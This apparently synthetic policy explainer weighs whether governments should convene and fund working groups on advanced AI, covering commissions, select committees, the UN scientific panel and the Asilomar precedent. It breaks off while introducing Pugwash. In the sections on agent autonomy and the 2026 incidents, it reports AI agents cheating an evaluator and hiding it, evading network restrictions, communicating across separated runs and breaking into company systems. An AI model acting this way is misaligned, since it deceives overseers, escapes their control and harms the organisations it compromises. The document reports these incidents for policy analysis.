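# Government-Convened Working Groups on Advanced AI: Whether to Fund Them and How They Have Been Built

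## What these bodies are and why governments are considering them now

A government-convened working group on advanced AI is a body that a government sets up to study what advanced AI means for public policy. "Advanced AI" refers to the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, including systems that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The government chooses the group's members, sets its question and calls its meetings, and may also fund it. Some groups consist of scientists who review research for the whole world, and others consist of officials who write policy for a single department. Each group has a defined question and a product to deliver, but no power to make law.

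### Seven forms

Sorting these bodies by what they produce and who controls them is more useful than sorting them by name, because a "task force" or a "panel" can be almost any kind of body.

| Form | What it produces | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Findings and recommendations on one subject, after which it dissolves | The legislature or executive picks the members; the members write the report | Economy of the Future Commission (US, still a bill) |
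| Advisory committee | Continuing advice, with no power to decide | The department or leader it advises, who appoints mainly outside members | Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (US) |
| Scientific assessment panel | A review of what research has established, what is in dispute and what is unknown, without policy recommendations | Its expert members, once in office | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN) |
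| Steering committee | Coordinated policy across departments or within one | Serving officials | AI Futures Steering Committee (Pentagon) |
| Research programme | New research on a set subject | An agency sets the subject and awards the money; researchers do the work | AI testbed programme (US, still a draft bill) |
| Standing conference | Discussion that accumulates from one meeting to the next | The host and the chairs, who set the agenda | Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN) |
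| In-house institute | Tests of AI systems and technical research | The department that employs its staff | AI Security Institute (UK) |

Some of the examples are only proposals. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the bill for the commission, which would recommend laws on AI and jobs, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. The testbed programme is part of a House draft described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Three federal science agencies would run it, and public and private laboratories would use it to evaluate AI systems together, so it is more like a shared facility than a grant scheme. The advisory committee deals with cybersecurity rather than AI, but its work is typical of such bodies. It advised its parent agency to clarify how companies qualify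 to join a government–industry partnership on cyber defence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

The Pentagon committee has a firmer basis. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to form it by April 1, 2026, and required quarterly meetings and a report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, describes the committee as the place where senior Pentagon officials will form the department's AI policy.

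Some bodies also fit more than one category. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026, looks like a steering committee because serving officials run it. But according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, it must also produce a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, which is closer to a commission's job.

### Six design choices

Whatever form the body takes, its founders still have to decide who appoints the members, who funds it, who serves on it, what it may keep secret, how long it lasts, and who must respond to its report.

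Politics enters most directly through appointments. Under the Warner–Rounds bill, party leaders in Congress would fill ten seats, with three each for the Senate majority leader and the House speaker and two for each minority leader. A party that controlled both chambers would fill six of the ten, and those ten lawmakers would then choose other members. For the UN's scientific panel, the secretary-general proposes 40 names after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, under the assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that both approaches are difficult because governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence for their assessments to be credible.

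Funding can come from a government's budget, from donors, or from both. The House draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's in-house institute. The UN panel has no comparable budget line. The General Assembly asked the secretary-general to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. Disclosure matters because a donor may have an interest in what the panel finds.

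Choosing members raises a similar worry. A conflict of interest is a member's financial or professional stake in what the body concludes, and the people who know most about the newest AI systems often work for the companies that sell them. Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, would accept that risk. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), she proposed a commission of congressional leaders, former officials, public-interest representatives, business representatives including AI developers, and independent experts. The General Assembly instead requires candidates for its panel to disclose their conflicts and allows no more than two members from any one country or employer.

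Secrecy lets a body see evidence it otherwise couldn't, but limits who can check its work. A White House order on AI security, Executive Order 14409, created a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the benchmarks and makes the final decision on which models meet them. A policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists objected that no outside expert can then catch a mistake, and that developers cannot see what the tests measure. The General Assembly avoided much of this problem by keeping its panel and its Dialogue out of military AI, but this left that subject to others.

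These bodies may last for months or indefinitely. Baird would give her commission six months to make a first report. The Warner–Rounds commission would publish one report within seven months of the bill's enactment and its final recommendations within 13. The UN panel's members serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel before their terms end, at its eighty-second session, which opens in 2027. A permanent office is not necessarily safer. The executive branch set up the US center without authorization from Congress, and the commerce secretary renamed it and changed its purpose on his own authority.

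The duty to answer is the easiest of the six to forget. The UN panel's co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and present an annual report at the Global Dialogue, but the founding resolution does not oblige any government to reply. Congress can likewise set aside a commission's recommendations. Founders who want a response have to require one from the start, for example by setting a deadline for a minister to publish a reply or by guaranteeing a vote.

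### Why one discipline is not enough

Conveners keep asking for mixed expertise because general-purpose AI systems are used in so many areas. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains in the panel's first report, including AI science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Seven specialists could cover these by each writing a chapter, but interdisciplinary work in the strict sense means that several fields produce one analysis together. The case for this harder approach is that some questions do not divide cleanly between fields.

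One such question is when an AI agent may act without human approval. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks with little or no supervision. Suppose a power company uses one to watch for intruders on its network. If the agent detected an attack, it could cut off part of the grid within seconds, or break into the attacker's machine and disable it. Should a person have to approve either action first?

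A small calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *q* the share of harmful actions that a human reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of each review, including delay. On average, review is worth its cost when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

In an invented example, one action in a thousand is harmful, each harmful action causes a $2 million loss, and a reviewer who costs $50 per review catches half of them. Review then prevents an average of $1,000 in losses per action, so the company should keep it. If the reviewer faces hundreds of requests an hour and catches only one harmful action in fifty, review prevents only $40 in losses per action, which is less than it costs.

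Computer scientists would have to estimate *p*, which is hard because an agent that does well in testing may behave differently in use. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's own evaluations cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Computer scientists would also have to show that an operator can stop an agent once it has started.

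Economists would work out *c* and *L* and ask who bears each. The alert reviewer in the earlier example saves $1,000 per action and costs $50. If the company pays only 4 percent of any loss and its customers bear the rest, the company saves only $40 per action, so it has a reason to drop a check that is well worth having for everyone else. Lawyers would work out how much of the loss the company pays, since that depends on liability rules. They would also ask whether breaking into the attacker's machine is a crime, regardless of how the costs and benefits compare.

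Philosophers would question the calculation itself. If cutting the power might kill a hospital patient, the death may not belong on the same scale as the repair bill. Human approval may also have value even when the reviewer catches no errors. Some people hold that an identifiable person should answer for such a decision, even if that person decides no better than the machine.

A military commander would bring experience with opponents who do not wait. Delay may then mean losing the substation, so that *c* is no longer $50. Commanders deal with this by giving subordinates limited authority in advance, so that they know which decisions to make alone and which to refer upward. A commander would also ask whether a foreign government might see the counterattack as an act of war.

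These answers depend on one another. A change in liability law gives the company a reason to hire more reviewers, which raises *q* and so changes how much autonomy is safe at a given error rate. Five separate chapters would miss these connections. Whether real panels produce the joint analysis is an empirical question.

### What revived the question in 2026

Governments had been setting up AI bodies for years before 2026, but that year the risks under discussion became less hypothetical. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that no human directed the individual steps. Around 1,200 agents exchanged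 more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones.

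In September AI developers themselves called for restraint, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. The heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Two days after the essay, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". Baird also found the developers' position odd, but concluded that when an industry warns against its own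 products, the argument over whether government should act is finished.

Politicians in Washington then put forward many differing proposals. Members of Congress had already introduced bills to require audits of AI developers and to make companies maintain a way to shut down their systems, and others announced plans for a ban on "superintelligence". The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the White House preferred an accord of largely voluntary measures, which Trump and six technology executives signed in September. Baird called for a commission in October.

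Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections, but the results did not settle who would convene a working group on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A new body can therefore face opposition from people who don't object to its purpose.

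At the UN, the debate moved from studying AI toward supervising it. On September 21, the day the panel published its findings on the break-in, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control. Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. He went further at a summit in Barbados on November 23, urging an international framework backed by independent oversight, which he wanted states to agree on by the following year (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

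### Four positions

Supporters of working groups convened and funded by government, including Baird, argue that a public body can bring legislators, officials, companies and outside experts together quickly enough to prepare good law. Others want expert bodies independent of government, because they think findings lose credibility once politicians choose the scientists or the questions. A third camp would put the effort into binding laws and permanent technical staff. It can cite Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, which describes congressional working groups that never got bills past basic proposals and road maps. The Trump administration would leave most of the work to industry. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports the administration's view that new restrictions could hinder American technology and that existing criminal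 and civil law can deal with wrongdoing.

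## The case for government to convene and pay

Supporters of a publicly convened and funded body make four claims. Understanding AI risk benefits everyone, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. Much of the evidence is confidential, and only government can demand it or clear people to read it. A body that elected officials appoint has a standing that a private group can't give itself. And AI falls under so many committees and departments that none of them can handle all of it.

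### Baird's commission

The proposal that Baird published on October 23, 2026 draws on most of these claims. She wants Congress to create a bipartisan commission whose congressional members would be the leaders of the committees for technology, commerce and national security. The people who control the relevant bills would then sit with the commission's outside members while they worked out what the bills should contain. Congress would put four questions to them:

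1. What is the federal government's role, and which capabilities must it urgently build? Baird points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation sits inside an agency that develops consensus standards and does not regulate.
2. What are the responsibilities of companies that develop AI and of those that deploy it, and how should government enforce them?
3. How should information about risks pass between developers and government, between agencies, and between the United States and its allies?
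4. Which international agreements are most urgent? Baird includes agreements with China, which she thinks has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI.

Her main reason is that Congress is unprepared and far from agreeing with the president. She thinks a commission would give people with different views a place to explore them in depth and learn from each other. She also cites precedents for quick rethinking, including the 9/11 Commission. After the Cold War, when some in Congress argued that the CIA had lost its purpose, a commission instead proposed turning the intelligence agencies toward new threats such as international terrorism.

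One objection is that a commission gives Congress an excuse to wait. Baird's answer is to require embedded independent reviewers and government safety reviews right away, while the commission works on the longer-term framework. Her timetable is harder to defend. She wanted the new Congress to be ready to act by spring. Six months from her essay would end in late April 2027, but the initial report would arrive in July at the earliest, even if that Congress created the commission in its first week in January and filled every seat at once. Baird also leaves open who would choose the members, what the commission would cost and whether it could compel testimony.

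### Who pays for shared understanding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce the supply for others and the supplier can't easily keep anyone from using it. A published finding about how AI agents evade supervision is a public good because every developer, regulator and bank can use it, whether or not they helped pay for the research.

Suppose a study costs *C* and is worth *v* to each of *n* organisations. The study is worth doing if *n* × *v* > *C*, but no organisation will pay for it alone unless *v* > *C*. For example, suppose a $30 million study is worth $5 million to each of ten developers. The study would be worth $50 million to them in total, but a developer that paid the whole bill would lose $25 million while its competitors got the results for free. The developer might also find that its own product was dangerous, which would give it another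 reason not to publish.

Companies do supply some information. In a letter to Senate leaders, published in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of organisations accepted that developers had made progress on voluntary agreements to open their work to outsiders. The coalition objected that the companies decide how far this transparency goes. Companies may therefore publish a good deal while leaving out what regulators most need.

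The argument supports public funding more directly than it supports a public convener, because government can pay for research without choosing a panel to interpret it. For example, the CREATE AI Act, a reintroduced bipartisan bill, would give more researchers access to a publicly supported national AI research resource, according to Senator Heinrich's office. However, the idea for that resource came from the final report of an earlier government body, the National Security Commission on AI, so even a government that only wants to fund research may need advice on what to fund.

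Supporters of a panel can also reply that research doesn't necessarily produce shared understanding. Senators can already read published papers, but they lack an account of the evidence that members of both parties accept. A hundred research grants could fail to produce such an account. This is a better argument for convening, but it depends on the panel reaching a joint view, and it doesn't explain why the convener has to be a government.

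### Access to confidential evidence

The coalition's letter also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the newest models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. Government has mainly relied on asking companies to cooperate. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks them to submit advanced models for federal testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. By early August the White House had reportedly finished a framework for these tests but hadn't disclosed its contents. Five Democratic senators wrote that a rigorous and predictable process would need a statute.

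On September 9, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders to start the next Congress by setting up a select committee on AI, meaning a committee of senators formed for that one subject. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, a release from his office, calls for the committee to have bipartisan leadership and membership, produce legislative recommendations that Congress can act on, and have the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Subpoena power would give senators a stronger tool than an informal task force, which must rely on what companies choose to share.

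Gallego proposed that the committee hold hearings on national security concerns and study AI's effects on workers, children, privacy, elections, infrastructure and energy demand. He argued that Congress does not have to settle experts' disagreements about timelines and probabilities before it responds.

In this proposal, access comes from subpoena power, which a government body can easily lack. U.S. Representative Ted Lieu's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) would have required federal agencies to give a commission information on request, but it gave the commission no power to compel companies to do the same. If the commission couldn't obtain testimony or documents, it would have had to notify the relevant congressional committees and investigative authorities and rely on them to act.

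Those committees can investigate without a new body. In September, a Senate subcommittee under Josh Hawley was already looking into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Hindustan Times reported. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will gain subpoena power in both chambers when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Even so, a committee chair who demands documents from the administration cannot force it to comply, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). A select committee would have the same difficulty getting the White House's testing framework.

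Government can also act without convening a committee. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Van Beek (2025) suggested creating an office within the National Security Council to track advanced AI, setting up a whistleblower programme for AI company staff, and having the Federal Trade Commission use its power to demand information about models suspected of harmful manipulation.

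A subpoena also can't obtain evidence that doesn't exist. If a developer never tested a model for a dangerous ability, it has no results to hand over. This is why the coalition asked for mandatory independent audits. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal likewise want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, and that they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough".

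Classified evidence is a better reason to involve government, since a private group cannot give its own members clearance to read it. But an official could clear the members of an independent group without choosing them or deciding what question the group studies.

### Standing, and what became of earlier bills

Representative Lieu argued for his commission mainly on grounds of legitimacy. According to his office, he said that members of Congress should be humble about how much they don't know. A bipartisan "blue ribbon" commission would make recommendations and show the public the reasoning and information behind them.

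The bill's appointment rules were meant to earn that trust. The commission would have had 20 members, split evenly between the two parties' picks. The president would have chosen eight, four of them from lists drawn up by the opposing party's leaders in Congress. Each party's leader in each chamber would have chosen three more. Members would have needed a background in computer science, civil society, industry and workforce, or government, and no single background could have made up a majority.

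Six Democrats and five Republicans sponsored the bill, but it evidently never received a committee vote. Lieu introduced it on June 20, 2023, and the House referred it to the Science Committee the same day. LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

If Congress had enacted the bill on the day it was introduced, the commission would have delivered its interim report by about February 2024, its final report by August 2024 and a follow-up by August 2025. It would then have closed within 30 days, about eight months before the first of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI. Congress would have had a regulatory framework to consider, but it could not have consulted the commission when the agents broke out.

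Two later bills have narrower subjects. The Warner–Rounds commission would deal mostly with jobs and the economy. In July 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Raphael Warnock introduced a bill for a 17-member Commission on Human Dignity, with experts in philosophy, ethics, religion, civil rights, medicine and technology. It would hold public hearings and publish reports and advisory opinions but have no regulatory power, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill, *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026). The sponsors proposed it because, they say, the federal government "lacks a dedicated forum" for such questions (*Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*, Senate Commerce Committee release). Both bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

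In *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026), experts told States Newsroom that the Cruz–Warnock plan had gaps. Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, supported the commission but wanted AI developers on it, because members need some understanding of the technology. Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, thought the plan left out prominent concerns such as job losses and deepfakes. He also warned that the commission could turn out "fairly partisan", because the president and congressional leaders would appoint members while one party controlled the government. The November elections made this less likely by giving Democrats control of Congress while Trump remains president. Still, a commission whose balance depends on the last election has a weaker claim to standing than one with Lieu's fixed split.

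Some supporters also weaken the claim. In a letter of November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper asked for a select committee with "power and resources" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He added that the committee would keep the subject in public view and help present Democrats as the party voters can trust with it. Republicans who read that have a reason to distrust the committee before it meets.

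Private groups can also influence government. By Baird's own account, federal agencies began to carry out the recommendations of a private task force that her foundation convened after September 11. Congress would probably find it harder to ignore a report by people its own leaders appointed, but neither Lieu's bill nor Baird's plan would require legislators to respond.

### Problems that cross committee lines

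Senator Ben Ray Luján made the argument about jurisdiction in a September 24 letter asking for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. AI affects national security, cybersecurity, biotechnology, energy, communications, financial markets and jobs, which the Senate divides among many committees. Luján wrote that the problem was not a lack of interest but that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). The new committee would hold hearings, coordinate the Senate's work, develop policy recommendations and bring in technical expertise (Keith, 2026).

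Luján accepted that task forces, caucuses and working groups had helped lawmakers learn about AI, but thought they couldn't replace an institution that builds up expertise, oversees companies over a long period and produces bipartisan legislation. His letter did not specify who would sit on the committee or exactly what it would control.

The House provides good evidence that the problem is real. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so its drafters split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July. The safety rules for the most powerful systems went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in a separate bill, which was still waiting for a hearing in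 mid-September.

The same history suggests that House leaders' control of the floor was a bigger obstacle than jurisdiction. The eleven bills cleared committee within two months of the draft's release, but none reached the House floor. The House's leaders largely decide what comes up for a vote, and Speaker Mike Johnson, whom a select committee can't overrule, had signalled that the chamber would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past the election. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a change aimed more directly at this kind of delay. It would speed up Senate floor consideration of qualifying bipartisan bills that committees had approved, with a two-thirds majority needed to pass them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

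It is also hard to decide how much power to give a select committee. Luján promised that it would "complement, not displace" the existing committees. If so, every AI bill would still have to go through them, and the new committee could only encourage them to work together. If the Senate instead let it write and approve bills, the existing chairs would lose control of a subject many of them want. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chairman, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea.

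Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost his bid to lead the Senate Democrats. Chuck Schumer won on December 1 and will lead a 56-seat majority from January, according to NEPM's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026). Before the vote, his spokeswoman said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs, which is a way to coordinate without a new committee.

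Schumer had already tried informal coordination in 2024, when he called the committee chairs together and urged them to advance AI bills (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*). His bipartisan working group had earlier issued a roadmap that proposed no specific legislation, according to The Washington Times (2024). Hickenlooper said in November 2026 that Congress had not made enough progress since then. The poor results of informal coordination are probably the best argument for a select committee, although they may also show that senators disagreed about what to pass.

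The Warner–Rounds bill would handle jurisdiction by putting the interested parties on one commission. The commission would include outside experts and members of committees such as Homeland Security, Armed Services, Commerce and Finance. The deputy secretaries of Education, Labor, Commerce and the Treasury would attend without a vote, according to FedScoop. The commission could settle disputes between committees before anyone drafted a bill, but its members would still have to persuade their own committees to accept the result.

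### Convening and funding as separate claims

Supporters often ask government both to convene working groups and to pay for them, but different arguments support each request. The public-good argument is a reason to spend money, while the arguments from standing and jurisdiction are reasons for officials to choose the members and call the meetings. Access to company records depends on legal powers that neither funding nor convening a group provides.

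Someone who trusts scientists to choose good questions, but doesn't trust politicians to choose the scientists, could want government only to pay for research or computing power and leave others to judge the results. Funding research can cost far more than convening a panel. The 2024 roadmap from the Senate AI Working Group endorsed at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, while the Cruz–Warnock bill would authorize $2 million a year for five years for its commission. Even the $100 million a year that the House draft would give the federal testing center is 50 times the commission's budget. A taxpayer could reasonably oppose the research spending and still support paying for a panel.

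Someone who thinks the main problem is that decision-makers don't talk to one another might support convening without funding. Lieu's bill authorized no money for its commission, though it let federal agencies lend employees as staff. Schumer's meeting with the chairs needed no new budget.

The case for government to both convene and pay is strongest when a body needs its own staff for a year or more. If government convenes such a body without paying for it, someone else must pay, and AI developers have both the money and an interest in the findings. Public funding avoids dependence on developers but creates dependence on legislators. For example, the Cruz–Warnock commission would expire in 2032 so that Congress could reconsider it, and members who wanted it renewed would have a reason not to offend the legislators who decide.

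## The case for expert bodies independent of government

Some people think experts should organise themselves, or that someone other than a minister should choose them, to avoid that kind of dependence. Their usual model is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. The US government paid for much of that meeting, so it was less independent than people tend to think.

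### Why distance might help

Whoever convenes a group frames its question, and honest experts could write very different reports depending on that question. If asked how a country can stay ahead in AI without accidents, they will take for granted that the country should be racing. They may conclude that it shouldn't be if they are asked instead whether anyone should build systems that match people at most intellectual work. The convenor also decides which harms count, how far ahead the members look and who qualifies as an expert. A minister who has already announced a policy has an obvious reason to choose a question that assumes the policy is right.

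Appointed members may also learn which conclusions the government welcomes without being told, because those who hope for a second term can see which colleagues get one. This is hard to prove in any particular case, but outsiders can't rule it out either, so a mild report from a minister's panel may persuade few people even if its members were candid.

Supporters also expect rival states to trust scientists more readily than each other's officials. If an American official warned that a type of AI system was too dangerous to build, Chinese officials might suspect a bargaining tactic. If the warning came from an American scientist's experiment, Chinese scientists could try to repeat the experiment. However, trust in a finding may not extend to a rule based on it. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, observes that scientists judge one another's discoveries internationally,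 while each country makes its own judgments about the ethics of research, largely because it pays for that research.

More practically, some scientists favor governing themselves because few other people understand the work. One scientist interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* called self-government "really our only option". But an AI expert in the same study worried that this would put "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop".

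### An Oxford plan for the UN panel

Experts can also keep some distance from governments inside an official body. In April 2025, while the UN was still negotiating the design of its scientific panel on AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a plan for one. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed three layers:

| Body | Size | Who chooses the members | Main job |
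|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council | 40 states | The General Assembly, for three-year terms | Approve the experts and the annual report |
| Expert Committee | 15–20 people | UN officials propose a slate; the council approves it | Write the annual report and oversee the working groups |
| Four working groups | 15–20 people each | The Expert Committee | Review evidence on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development |

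Nominations for the Expert Committee would be open. People who currently work for a government or a company, or who earn significant consulting fees from one, could not serve, but former employees could. Each working group, however, could include up to three members with ties to industry or civil society, because the panel would need current information. Companies would have their own advisory council, which would meet with the experts at least three times a year.

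The ban on government employees would need to define "government employee" carefully. Many of the world's leading universities, including China's, belong to the state, and a literal reading would exclude their professors. That would be a serious loss for a panel that rival states are supposed to trust.

Governments would also keep much of the control. An earlier UN draft had proposed 40 advisers serving in a personal capacity. Morse and colleagues would replace them with 40 member states, arguing that countries are more likely to act on a report they have approved. A single state could only add a dissenting footnote, and changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 states. But approving the whole report would take the same majority, so 14 states could block it. The working groups could still publish preliminary drafts of their own reports without waiting for the council.

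Officials would also take part in the drafting. Morse and colleagues suggest the British government's AI Security Institute as vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks, because it had helped produce the first International AI Safety Report. The General Assembly eventually chose a simpler design, with a single panel of experts.

### Asilomar, 1975

The 1975 meeting grew out of scientists' own worries. In June 1973, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire heard about a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that advises the US government, to study the hazards. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off one of his own experiments after a colleague phoned to object. He had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that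 lives in the human gut.

In July 1974, Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee that would write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting.

That meeting relied heavily on public money. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues state in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the academy sponsored it with funds from the National Cancer Institute (part of the NIH) and the National Science Foundation. The funds paid for the organisation and for many participants' travel and living expenses, including those of foreigners. Fredrickson calls the NIH the conference's "principal underwriter". Maxine Singer, one of the five organisers, worked at the NIH.

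The government funded Asilomar but did not convene it or choose the participants. Berg had the final say on invitations, and the organisers did not seek official representatives.

The meeting ran from February 24 to 27 and drew 155 people, 21 of them from the news media. Apart from the press, hardly any non-scientists attended; Green, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, recalls being one of five. He told the scientists that government would ultimately decide public policy on their work. On the third evening, another lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their laboratories. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then resolved to unite and finish what they had begun.

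The night before the last morning, the organisers drafted a statement that would let most of the research resume under containment rules. The rules combined physical barriers with weakened organisms that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for a pause but now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

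The new NIH committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH funded most of this research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) also credits the funding condition with making the rules enforceable. Years of hearings, local disputes and draft bills still followed, but Congress passed no restrictive national law.

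### Scientists frame questions too

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting limited its agenda to safety. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, defends this choice, arguing that the health risks were immediate while uses such as gene therapy were still far off. He also acknowledges that critics faulted the meeting for ignoring biological warfare. Twenty-five years later, many of the original leaders met again with historians, ethicists and officials. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), an essay by a participant, reports that they concluded the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organisers narrowed the question.

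Others had wanted a broader discussion. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people argued until midnight over the ethics of Berg's planned experiments, though Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) retells this episode from an earlier history. Cobb also notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent from Asilomar. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the meeting an open letter asking for public participation in the decision, but the attendees never formally discussed it.

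Asilomar therefore supports the argument that the convenor frames the question, but gives little reason to think a scientist will frame it more broadly than a minister. The narrow question made agreement possible and suited people who wanted to return to their experiments. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg as writing that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

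An independent convenor can share out some of this power. The organisers of an anniversary meeting in 2025 invited people with a wide range of expertise and attitudes toward biotechnology and included bioweapons in the discussions, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that participants could release any statement that at least 30 of them signed, so they did not all have to agree on one. This makes it easier for a minority to be heard, though it gives governments several answers instead of one.

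### Pugwash, Markle and the second Asilomar

The Pugwash conferences are the best-known attempt to use scientists as a channel between rival states. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat led the effort to bring 22 people, nearly all scientists, to the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. They came from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist born in the village, paid for the meeting.

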